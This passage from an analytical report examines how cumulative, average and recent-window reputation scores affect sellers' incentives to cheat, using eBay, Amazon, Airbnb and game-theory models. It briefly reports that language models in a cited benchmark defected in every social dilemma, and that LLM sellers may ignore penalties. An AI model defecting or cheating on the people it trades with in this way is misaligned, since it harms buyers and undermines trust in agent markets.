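# Reputation scores and cooperation: how cumulative, average and exponentially weighted schemes compare

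## How a score can make cooperation pay

A reputation score is a number that summarises how someone has behaved in past dealings. Strangers use it to decide whether to deal with that person, and at what price. On eBay, for example, buyers have sixty days after a purchase to rate the seller positive, neutral or negative, and eBay summarises these ratings in two ways beside the seller's listings. Tadelis's *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* describes a laptop seller with a score of 21,814 and a rating of 99.2% positive. The score is the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones across all the seller's sales, while the percentage covers only the last twelve months.

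Drivers, landlords and freelancers have scores too, and lately so do software agents that trade for their owners. Here, "seller" means anyone who could gain by cheating, and "buyer" means anyone who has to trust them. A marketplace can calculate a seller's score by adding the ratings up, averaging them, counting only recent ones or giving old ones gradually less weight. The choice affects how much a seller who cheats now will lose later.

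### The single sale

Tadelis starts with one sale between strangers. The buyer values an item at $25, the price is $15, and shipping costs the seller $5. The buyer pays first. If the seller ships the item, each side gains $10. If the seller keeps the money and ships nothing, the seller gains $15 and the buyer loses $15. Cheating therefore saves the seller $5, which is the gain from cheating, g.

A seller who cares only about money and will never meet the buyer again will cheat. A buyer who knows this will not buy, so each misses out on $10. Some sellers are honest whatever the incentives. If their share is p, buying is worth the risk when 10p − 15(1 − p) is at least zero, which requires p to be at least 0.6.

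Trade can continue even when buyers don't trust the seller. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003) describes an auction market with two grades of goods. The good grade costs the seller 1 to supply and is worth 3 to buyers; the shoddy grade costs nothing and is worth 1. The seller always promises the good grade but delivers the shoddy one. Buyers expect this and bid 1, so the seller earns 1 per sale. A seller who could make a binding promise would attract bids of 3 and earn 2 per sale. Buyers break even either way, but the seller earns 1 less per sale by not being believed.

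Language models behave in much the same way. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, cite a benchmark called CoopEval, in which every model defected in every social dilemma without a formal mechanism to support cooperation.

### Partners who return and partners who don't

Now suppose the same buyer returns every month as long as the seller has never cheated. Let the discount factor, δ, be the value to the seller today of one dollar of next month's profit. Cheating earns the seller an extra $5 now but loses $10 in every later month, a loss worth 10δ/(1 − δ) today. Honesty is more profitable when δ exceeds one third, which is a low threshold.

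Tadelis reaches the same threshold with only two months of trade, provided buyers start out believing that more than 60% of sellers are honest. An opportunistic seller who ships in the first month passes for an honest one and can then make $15 by cheating in the second. Shipping means giving up $5 in the first month, which is worthwhile if 15δ is at least 5. The prospect of a second sale is then enough to make the seller ship the first time, though the second buyer still gets cheated.

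Most online buyers do not return to the same seller. Dellarocas cites a five-month sample of eBay trades in which 89% of buyer-seller pairs did business exactly once. A buyer who was never coming back cannot punish a cheat by staying away. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the game theory, explains that if people can leave a partner at will and find a new one who knows nothing about them, there is no equilibrium in which everybody always cooperates. Anyone could cheat, leave, and repeat this with each new trusting partner.

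Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that a community whose members keep changing partners can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, that is updated systematically. Kandori also gave an example in which cooperation survives even though people know only their own experience. Wolitzky is sceptical of results of this second kind, because a little uncertainty about what sort of players are in the population is enough to make collective punishment fail. The community then needs sanctions aimed at particular offenders, which require a great deal of information. Wolitzky sees essentially two ways to support cooperation in very large populations: either small groups deal with each other repeatedly, or people can consult a central source of information about their current partner. A reputation score is one such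 central source, and the people who act on it are mostly third parties whom the cheat never harmed.

A score records what a seller did but not why, which can prevent cooperation in a symmetric dilemma. There, the only way to punish a cheat is to cheat back, and the punisher's record then looks as bad as the offender's. Wolitzky reports that if cheating gains more against a cooperator than against another cheat, records of a player's own actions alone cannot support cooperation in any strict equilibrium (one in which every player would lose by departing from it). This problem largely disappears when players can decline to deal. Buyers in a marketplace punish sellers this way, by shopping elsewhere or bidding less, so a simple tally of the seller's conduct can be enough.

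### The loop from action to score and back

When a marketplace scores its sellers, every sale follows the same cycle. Buyers use sellers' scores to decide whom to buy from and how much to pay. The winning buyer pays, and the seller then chooses whether to deliver honestly or cheat. The buyer inspects what arrives and leaves a rating. The marketplace uses the rating to update the seller's score, which the next buyers see.

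The seller chooses whether to cheat after today's price is fixed, so cheating loses the seller nothing on today's sale. The only deterrent is the effect on later sales, which disappears if the buyer leaves no rating or later buyers ignore the score. The deterrent also fails, less visibly, when the marketplace records the bad rating accurately but the published score hardly moves.

A better score may bring a higher price, more customers, or both. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the volume of business, which depends on how good the ratings are and how long the record behind them is. A 99% rating from a handful of sales is worth less than the same rating from thousands.

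### Choosing good sellers and keeping sellers good

A score may help buyers with either of two problems. Adverse selection arises when buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones before dealing with them. Moral hazard is the seller's temptation to cheat when the buyer can neither see nor control what the seller does. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, illustrate both with a restaurant. Diners can learn whether the chef has talent but cannot change it. The chef also chooses each day between fresh and cheap ingredients, and diners need a way to make the cheap choice unprofitable.

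Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, illustrate the same distinction with a web service and a barber. The web service runs one program for all its clients. Some clients get worse results than others only by chance, and past feedback serves as a statistical estimate of what the next client will get. The barber must take care with each customer separately and would save time by doing a sloppy job. Feedback is useful here because a barber who gives a bad shave today loses business later.

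These two jobs call for different score designs. If quality never changes and ratings differ only by chance, an old rating is as informative as a new one, and the best estimate weights them all equally. The barber's incentive to be careful, however, depends on how far today's rating will move the scores that future customers see. A long, accurate record may therefore be excellent for estimating quality but give him almost no reason to take care. Real markets have both problems at once (Tadelis's example has honest and opportunistic sellers side by side), but the model below deals only with moral hazard, the incentive to cheat.

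### The condition for honesty

*Evaluation and Design of Online Cooperative Feedback Mechanisms for Reputation Management*, by Fan, Tan and Whinston, models a seller who offers the same item in every period to a changing set of buyers. An honest delivery receives a rating of +1 and a cheating one a rating of −1. The price is the score times v, where v is what the item would fetch if buyers fully trusted the seller, so a seller with a score of 0.5 receives half of v. Economists would call this rule for turning a score into earnings a price function. It suits scores that stay within fixed bounds, such as averages, but a running total can grow without limit and needs a different rule. Honest delivery costs the seller g more than cheating.

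Let w_k be the weight that today's rating will carry in the score k periods from now. In a simple average of ten ratings, for instance, each rating has a weight of one tenth. Comparing honesty with cheating then takes four steps.

1. If the seller is honest, today's rating contributes +w_k to the score k periods ahead. If the seller cheats, it contributes −w_k. The difference is 2w_k.
2. The price in that period therefore differs by 2v·w_k.
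3. From today's point of view, that difference is worth 2v·δ^k·w_k.
4. Adding up all future periods gives the full cost of cheating, and honesty pays if this is at least g.

Dividing both sides by two gives the condition:

v × (δ·w_1 + δ²·w_2 + δ³·w_3 + …) ≥ g/2

The half on the right comes only from the rating scale, not from a smaller temptation to cheat. A seller who switches from cheating to honesty moves the rating from −1 to +1, a distance of two, so each unit of weight has twice the effect it would have with ratings of 0 and 1, where the right-hand side would be g. Fan and colleagues derive the half differently. They treat the rating as if it were continuous and examine how profit changes as it rises. Since cost rises by g over a distance of two, it rises by g/2 per unit.

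When the weights do not depend on the seller's behavior, the condition for cooperation to be profitable does not depend on the seller's present score or later conduct. Today's rating shifts each future price by the same amount whether the seller plans to cooperate or cheat next month. Each decision can therefore be analyzed separately, and scoring schemes differ only in their weights.

Fan and colleagues illustrate their model with v = 1, g = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, which this report uses as its running example. The discounted sum of the weights must then be at least 0.35. This is a fairly severe test, since cheating saves 70% of the highest price the seller could charge. If a cheating seller has no costs, a seller with a perfect score keeps 0.30 per sale by being honest and 1.00 by cheating.

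Suppose, for illustration, that a rating makes up 0.2 of the next score, 0.1 of the one after that, and none of any later score. The discounted weights sum to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.9025 × 0.1, or about 0.28. Cheating gains the seller 0.70 now and loses about 0.56 later, so the seller cheats. If the second weight is 0.2 instead, the sum is about 0.37 and the loss is about 0.74, so honesty is slightly better. Small weights can also be enough if they last. A rating that kept the same weight forever would need a weight of only about 0.018, because at this discount factor a permanent income of 1 per period, starting next period, is worth 19 today.

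When the condition is met, honesty is better for the seller than cheating, but it can still lose money. If honest delivery costs 0.7, a newcomer with a score of 0.5 loses 0.2 on each honest sale. Dellarocas notes that such early losses are common in models of reputation, and that sellers will bear them only if later margins on good quality are high enough.

### What the condition takes for granted

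Ratings must be truthful. In the eBay sample that Dellarocas cites, buyers left feedback on about half of their purchases and 99.1% of it was positive, which could mean that sellers behaved well or that unhappy buyers kept quiet. If one rating in ten is wrong, in either direction, the gap between the ratings that honest and cheating sellers can expect shrinks by a fifth, and the sum in the running example must reach about 0.44 instead of 0.35. To counter deliberate misreporting, Jurca and Faltings propose first giving the seller a chance to admit failure and refund the client. If the seller instead claims success and the client disagrees, both pay a penalty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) concerns marketplaces where the sellers are language models and the platform sees only noisy and biased complaints. It questions whether the seller weighs gains and losses at all,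 which the condition also requires. A model that responds to the wording of its prompt may not react to a penalty that would deter a profit-maximiser.

The seller must also keep one identity. A seller about to abandon an account has no future sales under that name, so the left-hand side of the condition falls to zero and cheating on the last sale is profitable under any scoring rule. Wolitzky points out that where new names are free, an established seller can never be worse off than a newcomer, which limits how severe any punishment can be. Gatta and colleagues add that a good reputation brings in more business and therefore more to steal, so g may grow with the score. The running example holds g constant.

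Finally, buyers follow a fixed price rule: they pay the score times v, regardless of what they expect the seller to do. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies how bidders behave as a group, but they cite empirical work that supports it. More sophisticated buyers would consider what a seller with a given score is likely to do next, as buyers do in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022), where they see only summary statistics of the seller's recent actions. The advantage of a fixed rule is that any difference in the seller's incentives between two schemes must come from the weights.

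## Cumulative sums

The simplest way to score a seller is to keep a running total, as eBay does, with neutral comments counting as zero. Ratings never expire, so today's rating counts in full in every future score, and every weight w_k in the condition for honesty equals 1. A seller with a high total still has almost no reason to behave well because of the price function, even though these weights seem to provide the strongest possible deterrent.

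### eBay's rules

eBay's own vocabulary is confusing. In eBay's *Feedback*, a tutorial for members, "Feedback score" means the total. In eBay's *Seller ratings*, a help page for buyers, the same phrase means the percentage of positive ratings, and the total is called the "star rating". Here the score is always the total.

According to the tutorial, a repeat rating from the same partner counts only if the later transaction ended in a different week. The rule used to be stricter. O'Reilly's *Diplomacy and Feedback*, a chapter from an old guide to eBay, describes a limit of one point per partner. Yahoo used the same kind of sum on its auction site in the early 2000s but counted only each partner's latest rating. Such limits make it harder for two friends to raise a score by trading back and forth, but they don't stop a seller from buying ratings from many accounts.

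eBay has recently changed what happens when a buyer leaves no rating. eBay's *Updates to Feedback* announced automatic positive ratings for British sellers from the end of April 2025. The American version began on September 3, 2025, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay US August 2025 Seller Update* (2025), and eBay's *Get recognised for great service* gave March 2026 as the start in Australia. An order qualifies if its tracked parcel arrives on time and the buyer neither reports a problem nor leaves a rating within seven days. If the buyer leaves a rating later, it replaces the automatic one.

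### Why the price has to flatten

A cumulative score would work very well if every point raised the price by the same amount. In the running example, 0.018 per point would be enough to deter cheating. But at that rate the price would reach v, the most a sensible buyer would pay, after about 54 honest sales. To keep rising without passing v, the price has to rise more and more slowly.

Buyers also learn less from each additional rating. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimate that 25 transactions are enough to predict an eBay seller's type with over 95% likelihood, so later ratings add little. Consistent with this, Livingston (2005), in *How Valuable Is a Good Reputation*, found that eBay bidders strongly reward a seller's first few good reports and later ones far less.

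### When cheating starts to pay

Fan and colleagues use this to prove that always being honest is not a seller's best plan under a cumulative score. They assume that the price rises with the score by smaller and smaller amounts and never exceeds v. They also let buyers see the number of negative ratings, which the argument below leaves out for now.

1. An honest sale adds a point to the score and a dishonest one removes a point. The effect lasts forever.
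2. The next point raises the price by some amount. Later points raise it by less, because the curve flattens.
3. The future value of a point is therefore at most that first rise multiplied by δ/(1 − δ), which is 19 in the running example.
4. As the score grows, the rise shrinks towards zero. The gain from cheating, g, stays where it was, so at some score cheating becomes more profitable.

For example, if v is 1 and the price is R/(R + 10), where R is the score, then the price curve has slope 10/(R + 10)², so a point is worth at most 190/(R + 10)². Honesty requires a point to be worth at least 0.35.

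| Score | Price | Most that one more point can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 13 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 14 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.004 |

The value of a point falls below 0.35 at a score of about 13. This estimate overstates the incentive to be honest, because it assumes that a point's effect on the price never changes. If a seller plans to stay honest afterwards, that effect shrinks as the score rises, so cheating once is already profitable at a score of 4.

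Fan and colleagues prove only that the seller will cheat at least once. If buyers see nothing but the total, the seller in this example does much worse than that. The most profitable plan is to build the score up to 14 and then cheat on every other sale, so that the score moves between 13 and 14 forever. If cheating costs nothing, each honest sale then loses about 0.13, and the dishonest sale after it brings in 0.58. (A seller starting from zero would never recover the losses of the first fourteen sales, so the example suits someone who already has a record.)

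### Other price curves

I chose R/(R + 10) for convenience—

so it is fair to ask how much depends on it. Replacing the 10 with another number doesn't rescue honesty. With a smaller number the price climbs quickly and flattens early, and with a larger one it climbs so slowly that no point is ever worth much. Whatever the number, the value of a point falls below 0.35 by a score of about 13.6. Patience makes more difference. With the original curve and a discount factor of 0.99, perhaps because sales come more often, the crossing point moves to about 43, and with 0.999 to about 159.

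When buyers see only the total, the proof needs only that the price never falls as the score rises and never exceeds v; the curve doesn't have to flatten steadily. An honest seller's price then approaches a limit, and eventually slipping back two points costs the seller less than cheating gains.

Rewards may come in steps, for example. eBay's *Building Your Buyer's Trust*, a guide for sellers in Malaysia, sets a target of 100 positive ratings. Suppose a score of 100 or more earns a premium of half the item's value, and the score has no other effect. A seller who has reached 100 does best to deliver honestly at 100 and cheat at 101, and so never loses the premium.

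According to the same advice, a higher score brings a higher place in eBay's search results. Although v limits the price of one sale, it doesn't limit the number of customers. If each point keeps attracting more buyers, the incentive to be honest can last much longer, at least until the seller runs out of stock or there are no more buyers to attract.

The fixed price rule is open to doubt here, because the seller who hovers between 13 and 14 cheats half the time, and a buyer who worked this out would bid less. *Reputation mechanism design in online trading environments with pure moral hazard* gives a more favourable result for a simplified version of eBay's system, which can achieve the greatest efficiency possible in that setting, however many recent ratings the profile summarises. Some loss remains because honest sellers sometimes get unfair bad ratings. The result covers only the best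 case for a profile of recent ratings, so it does not show that an unlimited total keeps sellers honest.

Some experimental evidence also supports simple totals. In *Essays on Reputation Mechanisms in E-Commerce*, Yu compared buyers who saw a seller's past choices in order with buyers who saw only how often the seller had made each choice. Efficient outcomes were more common in the second group. However, those buyers could see how often the seller had cheated, which a single net score hides.

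### Publishing the negatives

eBay does not hide it. O'Reilly's *Appraise an eBayer's Reputation* describes a profile page that lists the numbers of positive, negative and neutral comments separately. Fan and colleagues therefore let the price depend on the number of negatives as well as the score. Cheating now hurts the seller in two ways, by lowering the score and by adding a negative to the list.

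They assume that buyers forgive a few negatives as mistakes or disputes but react increasingly strongly as the number grows. At some point, one more negative lowers the next price so much that cheating cannot be profitable. In the running example, a fall of about 0.74 in the next price would be enough. The seller will probably stop cheating well before that, because the negative stays on the record and lowers later prices too. If its effect never faded, a fall of only 0.037 per sale would outweigh the gain from cheating.

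This limit on cheating rises with the score, because buyers tolerate more negatives from a seller with a longer record. Five negatives look much worse beside 50 positives than beside 5,000. A busy seller can therefore get away with more cheating by making more honest sales. If buyers look only at the share of negatives, they limit only the rate of cheating, and the number of cheated buyers can grow forever.

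The proof that permanent honesty fails also has a gap once negatives are public. Fan and colleagues show that the value of an extra point shrinks to zero, but they assume only that the harm from a negative does not grow with the score, when the proof needs that harm to become small too. Suppose a negative lowered every later price by a tenth of v, however high the seller's score. Cheating once would then cost 1.9 in the running example and gain 0.7, so an established seller would do best to stay honest. Their conclusion holds if buyers become almost indifferent to a first negative on a long record. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about buyers and does not follow from using a cumulative score.

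Dellarocas shows in *Analyzing the economic efficiency of eBay-like online reputation reporting mechanisms* that if buyers are lenient when they rate sellers, they need to be correspondingly strict when they read sellers' profiles. A marketplace where people rarely leave negative ratings can still deter cheating, but only if buyers give each one a lot of weight.

### Volume in place of honesty

A total also rewards sellers simply for trading more, so any seller who is honest more than half the time can reach any score, given enough trades. A seller who cheats in one trade out of four gets three positives and one negative every four trades, a net gain of two points, and so reaches a score of 200 after 400 trades. An honest newcomer with 50 trades has a score of 50. On the curve above, buyers would pay the cheat 0.95 and the newcomer 0.83, although the cheat has left 100 buyers worse off.

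eBay's automatic ratings make this easier. cllct's *eBay aims to boost seller trust with Automated Feedback feature* (2025) quotes eBay's figure that only about one buyer in three leaves feedback. Suppose that one third always rate truthfully and the others neither rate nor complain. Under the old rule, a seller who sent shoddy goods every time would lose a point every three sales on average. If the parcels arrive on time, the same seller now gains a point every three sales, because two silent buyers produce two positives and the third leaves a negative. Honest sellers gain faster as well, so the gap between honest and dishonest sales is still two thirds of a point. But everyone reaches the flat part of the price curve sooner.

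A buyer's silence may be a sign of a poor sale. Nordqvist (2026), in *An eBay experiment found seller feedback could do more when buyers left*, reports on a field experiment by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis that used a measure with every transaction in its denominator, including those without feedback, so an unrated sale lowered the seller's standing. Giving extra weight in search results to sellers who did well on this measure improved the quality of purchases and brought more buyers back. eBay's automatic rating counts an unrated sale in the seller's favour, although the conditions on delivery and complaints exclude some of the bad sales.

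### What a total does well

The number of trades is still useful to know, and an average omits it. A short spotless record is weak evidence because a seller who cheats at random in a quarter of trades has nearly a one in four chance of getting through the first five without cheating. The chance of getting through fifty is less than one in a million. A buyer therefore learns more from a total of 50 with no negatives than from a perfect average alone, which could come from only five trades.

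A seller with a high total also loses something by abandoning the account. In *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006), an established dealer sold matched lots of postcards under the usual name and under new ones, and buyers' willingness to pay differed by 8.1% of the selling price. The difference is much larger in the running example, where a seller with a score of 200 gets 0.95 per sale and a newcomer gets nothing.

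But a seller who cheats once keeps the account. The score goes to 199 instead of 201, and the next price is lower by less than 0.0005. The seller would lose the whole value of the record only if the marketplace closed the account, a penalty the scoring rule does not provide.

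## Lifetime averages and the weight of a long record

An average avoids two of the total's faults. It cannot rise above 1, so sellers gain nothing from volume alone, and the price can rise linearly to v without having to level off. According to Airbnb's *Why reviews matter*, a listing shows its average star rating once three guests have rated it. The simplest version is the lifetime average, which gives equal weight to every rating since the seller's first sale. The incentive to be honest still eventually disappears, because each new rating moves the average less than the one before.

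### How one rating fades

Take a seller about to make sale number t. The published score is the mean of the t − 1 ratings so far, and the next rating changes it like this:

new score = (1/t) × new rating + ((t − 1)/t) × old score

The first rating is the whole score, the tenth is a tenth of it and the hundredth is a hundredth. Each rating then goes on losing weight as others join it, to 1/(t + 1) after one more sale, 1/(t + 2) after two, and so on. With these weights, the condition for honesty becomes

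δ × v × Σ δⁿ/(t + n) ≥ g/2, summing over n = 0, 1, 2, …

Every term in the sum shrinks as t grows. In the running example, the left-hand side is at most 19/t, so it approaches zero, while the right-hand side stays at 0.35.

Fan and colleagues' Proposition 2 therefore states that the seller's dominant strategy is to be honest before a threshold, t*, and to cheat after it. "Dominant" means that the choice is best whatever the seller does on other sales. At the first sale the sum is −ln(1 − δ) times v, and since g is less than v, any discount factor above 0.4 is enough to keep a new seller honest.

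| Sale number | How far cheating lowers the next score | Total cost of cheating, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.99 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.82 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| 39 | 0.051 | 0.711 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.697 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.17 |

Cheating gains 0.70. It costs slightly more than that at sale 39 and slightly less at sale 40, so t* lies between the two.

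Because a lifetime average changes slowly after many ratings, it also discourages sellers from reforming. A seller with 39 good ratings and 39 bad ones has an average of zero and would need 702 honest sales in a row to raise it to 0.9.

### Thirty-nine good sales, then thirty-nine bad ones

The seller in the example is honest 39 times and then cheats on every sale. The first dishonest sale still fetches the full price of 1, because the score is perfect when the buyer pays. The next fetches 0.95, and the one after that about 0.90. The average and the price both reach zero after 39 dishonest sales.

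If shoddy goods cost nothing to supply, a seller at the fortieth sale does better by ruining the account than by staying honest. Running the score down to zero and then closing the shop is worth about 9.7 at that point, compared with 6 for staying honest forever.

Past that point the linear price rule stops making sense because it gives a negative price. Fan and colleagues restrict the score to between 0 and 1 on the grounds that a seller with a negative reputation can rarely stay in business. Under their own proposition, however, the seller's score leaves that range.

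Cheating remains dominant after t* even if the price cannot fall below zero, because a floor can only reduce the effect of a rating on later prices. The floor also removes the last part of the punishment for cheating, so a seller who plans to switch once from honesty to cheating does best to switch after 34 sales instead of 39.

The buyers in this example also respond only to the average. By the sixtieth sale the seller has cheated twenty times in a row, yet buyers still pay the average of 0.32. A buyer who could see the dates of the ratings would pay nothing. But suppose buyers worked out the threshold and refused to buy from the fortieth sale on. The thirty-ninth sale would then be the last, so the seller would cheat on it, and buyers would have to stop one sale earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier sale, back to the first. The honest phase therefore depends on the fixed price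 rule, and the calculation is better read as a measure of how much discipline the published average can provide than as a forecast of what sellers will do.

### Steeper prices and busier sellers

A steeper price rule delays the switch to cheating but doesn't prevent it. Suppose buyers pay nothing for a score below 0.9, and the price then rises in a straight line to v at a score of 1. Each point of the average now changes the price ten times as much for a seller near the top, but cheating still becomes profitable by about sale 524 at the latest.

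A lifetime average creates a different incentive when a reward depends on meeting a threshold. Airbnb, for example, requires its "Superhosts" to keep an average of at least 4.8 stars. If a similar badge required a lifetime average of 0.9 on the scale used here, a seller exactly at the threshold would have a strong reason to be honest, however long their record. But the same seller could also cheat on one sale in twenty indefinitely and keep the badge.

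Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they left the number of transactions out of the price. Including it would not solve the problem, because a dishonest sale lengthens the record as much as an honest one.

Patience matters much more. With a discount factor of 0.99, t* rises from about 40 to about 207, and with 0.999 it rises to about 2,083. Because t* is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − δ), a seller who trades ten times as often reaches the threshold after ten times as many sales, but on about the same date. A busy seller who discounts the future by 5% a year reaches it after about forty years, which is too far off to be much of a concern. One who has an even chance of leaving the market in any given year reaches it after about three years. A lifetime average is therefore weakest in markets with high seller turnover, which is also where buyers most need a score.

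### Buyers who learn properly

The economist Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns has neither a crude score nor buyers who take one at face value, but the incentive still fades in the same way.

In this model a worker has a fixed ability that neither the worker nor employers know. Output in each period is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see past output but not effort, and they pay in advance for the output they expect. This gives the worker a reason to work harder, because employers who mistook the extra output for ability would pay more later. Employers know this, so they subtract the effort they expect from output when they estimate ability, and the extra work does not mislead them. The worker still cannot ease off, because employers would mistake the lower output for lower ability.

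Hörner and Lambert (2020), in *Motivational Ratings*, give a compact version. Ability varies around a mean of zero with variance Σ₀, and luck has a variance of 1. After t periods, the employers' best estimate of ability is

(sum of past outputs, each minus the effort expected) / (t + 1/Σ₀)

Every period has the same weight, so this is a lifetime average with one adjustment. The extra 1/Σ₀ in the denominator pulls the estimate towards the mean, as though the record had begun with 1/Σ₀ periods of average output. When the quantity being estimated is fixed, a careful statistical estimate is therefore almost the same as the simple average a naive marketplace would use.

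If effort costs the worker half its square and the career has no fixed end, effort in period t is

δ × Σ δⁿ/(t + n + 1/Σ₀), summing over n = 0, 1, 2, …

This is the sum from the seller's condition for honesty, with 1/Σ₀ added to t. If ability and luck vary equally (Σ₀ = 1) and the discount factor is 0.95, the worker's effort in the first period is 2.15, more than twice the efficient level of 1. Effort drops below the efficient level in the eighth period, to about 0.35 in the thirty-ninth and to 0.16 in the hundredth. If employers know a lot about the worker at the start, so that Σ₀ is only 0.1, effort in the first period is just 0.86.

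Holmström's published formula for the case of fixed ability started the sum one period too early, so it counted a reward in the current period. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, points out that this is wrong because employers have already paid the current wage. The corrected formula has the form given above, and Holmström's conclusions still hold. Heinsalu also shows that effort falls to zero as the reward vanishes only if even the first bit of effort is a burden. People who don't mind doing a certain amount of work will keep doing that much.

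The employment case differs from the seller's problem in two ways. Effort can take any value, so it declines gradually, whereas a seller who must either deliver or cheat switches all at once. Employers who expect less effort also pay less, so they lose nothing on average, unlike the buyers who keep paying for an out-of-date score.

### Why a reputation wears out

Holmström's result depends on assumptions such as ability and luck following bell curves. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved a much more general result about reputations for honesty. In the simplest version of their model, a long-lived seller meets a series of buyers who each buy once. The buyers don't know whether the seller is a committed type, who always behaves the same way, or an ordinary type, who maximises profit.

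Their theorem assumes that buyers see only noisy public signals of what the seller did, and that any signal can follow any action. It also assumes that, given enough signals, buyers could tell from the frequencies how a seller with a fixed habit was behaving. Buyers must have a single best response to the committed type's conduct, and that conduct and response together must not be an equilibrium of a one-off sale. If the committed type is honest, this last condition means that an ordinary seller would cheat a trusting buyer if there were no future to consider. Under these conditions, in every Nash equilibrium, buyers eventually learn with probability one that an ordinary seller is ordinary, however patient the seller is.

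The proof works by contradiction.

1. Suppose buyers never find out. The signals must then look the same from both types in the long run, so buyers must expect an ordinary seller to behave like a committed one.
2. They therefore respond as they would to a committed seller, and go on doing so almost regardless of the latest signal.
3. An ordinary seller can then cheat at almost no cost, since a single bad signal might be bad luck and barely changes a settled belief.
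4. The ordinary seller therefore does cheat, which contradicts what buyers expected in the first step.

In the third step, the buyers' beliefs have the same inertia as the score. Each lapse does negligible damage to the seller's reputation, but buyers eventually learn from the accumulated lapses what kind of seller they are dealing with.

The argument depends on noise. If buyers could see every action perfectly and the committed type never cheated, a single lapse would expose an ordinary seller, and fear of this could keep the seller honest permanently. Fan and colleagues' ratings are perfectly accurate, so their buyers could have used this threat, but averaging removes it because a seller with 99 positives and one negative still scores 0.98. Real ratings contain mistakes and grudges, so a marketplace that expelled sellers for a first negative would soon lose honest ones too.

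The theorem doesn't specify how long a reputation lasts, and it may last a very long time. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had shown earlier that a sufficiently patient seller who might be the committed type earns, on average over the whole future, nearly as much as a seller who could promise to be honest. The two results are compatible because a patient seller can collect most of the value of a reputation before losing it, and only the later buyers suffer.

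A seller who loses the reputation doesn't have to cheat every time. Cripps and colleagues give an example in which a seller earns 2 from honesty and 3 from cheating when the buyer is trusting, and 0 and 1 when the buyer is wary. In a one-off sale the seller cheats, the buyer is wary and the seller earns 1. If the sale is repeated, there is an equilibrium in which everybody knows the seller is ordinary but the seller is still honest half the time, because each buyer's trust depends on the latest signal and not on the long record. If good signals follow nine in ten honest sales and two in ten dishonest ones, a very patient seller can earn about 1.86 per sale this way.

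Later theorists found several ways to make reputations last. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) lists competition between sellers, types that change over time and buyers with limited memory.

### Accuracy against incentive

In Hörner and Lambert's version of the career model, informing buyers can conflict with motivating sellers. After t periods, the remaining variance in employers' beliefs about a worker's ability and the weight of the latest output in their estimate both equal 1/(t + 1/Σ₀). As employers learn more about the worker's ability, they therefore give less weight to the latest output, in the same proportion. Hörner and Lambert call the two goals "not necessarily aligned", and they find that the rating that draws the most effort differs from the best estimate of ability.

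Once quality changes, equal weights are no longer the most accurate choice either. In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012) found that an average of Yelp restaurant reviews was much more informative when adjusted for differences between reviewers and for changes in quality. App stores have moved away from lifetime averages for a similar reason. Google said in 2019 that developers wanted a rating of the current app, "not what it was years ago" (GamesIndustry.biz, *Google Play ratings system overhauled to account for recent scores*). Shopify gave much the same reason for the same change in 2020 (*Update to how app ratings are calculated*). Google still shows developers the lifetime average, but the public sees a figure weighted towards recent ratings (*View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews*). Neither company mentioned incentives, but this weighting also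 means that a developer who lets an app decline sees its rating fall sooner.

The conflict is real when the trait stays fixed. Even then, an accurate record can protect buyers if they use it to choose which sellers to keep. Kartik and colleagues model voters who can permanently replace an officeholder. Some politicians in the model always work hard, and the rest would prefer to shirk. When incentives are too weak to make the shirkers work in every period, voters in every equilibrium eventually settle on a politician who works hard without incentives. The same might happen in a marketplace if it had enough sellers of that kind and if dropped sellers could not return under new names. Until buyers drop an opportunistic seller, the lifetime average deters that seller least when the record is longest.

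## Averages over a recent window

A lifetime average stops deterring cheats because its denominator keeps growing. A marketplace can prevent this by averaging only the last T ratings. Once a seller has T ratings, each new one replaces the oldest and has a weight of 1/T for the next T sales. Cheating once therefore lowers the score by 2/T for T sales and has no effect afterwards.

A recent window also makes reform realistic. With a window of 50, a seller with nothing but bad ratings needs 48 honest sales to reach a score of 0.9, whereas under a lifetime average a seller with 39 good and 39 bad ratings needed 702.

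### The percentages that shoppers see

The big marketplaces measure their windows in time, usually a year. According to Web Retailer's seller guide *eBay Feedback*, eBay calculates its percentage by dividing positive ratings from the last twelve months by positives and negatives together. Neutral ratings don't count, and the limit on repeat ratings is the same as for the total. One seller in the guide had 81,309 positives and 2,856 negatives, which gives 96.6%, or 0.93 on the scale used here.

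Amazon divides the number of positive ratings (four or five stars) by the number of all ratings, so a three-star rating lowers the percentage. According to Amazon's *About Feedback Manager*, shoppers see the twelve-month percentage if the seller has had more than ten ratings in that time. Otherwise, they see the lifetime percentage. Amazon also rounds to the nearest whole number, so a seller with one bad rating in 250 still has 100%.

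For the eBay seller above, a one-year window contains 84,165 ratings, so one more bad rating would lower the score by only about 0.00002. But the seller would make a great many sales at the lower score, and whether the total loss is enough to deter bad behavior depends on how long the window is compared with the seller's patience.

### Fifty ratings or fifty-one

With a weight of 1/T for T sales, the condition for honesty becomes

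v × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)/T ≥ g/2

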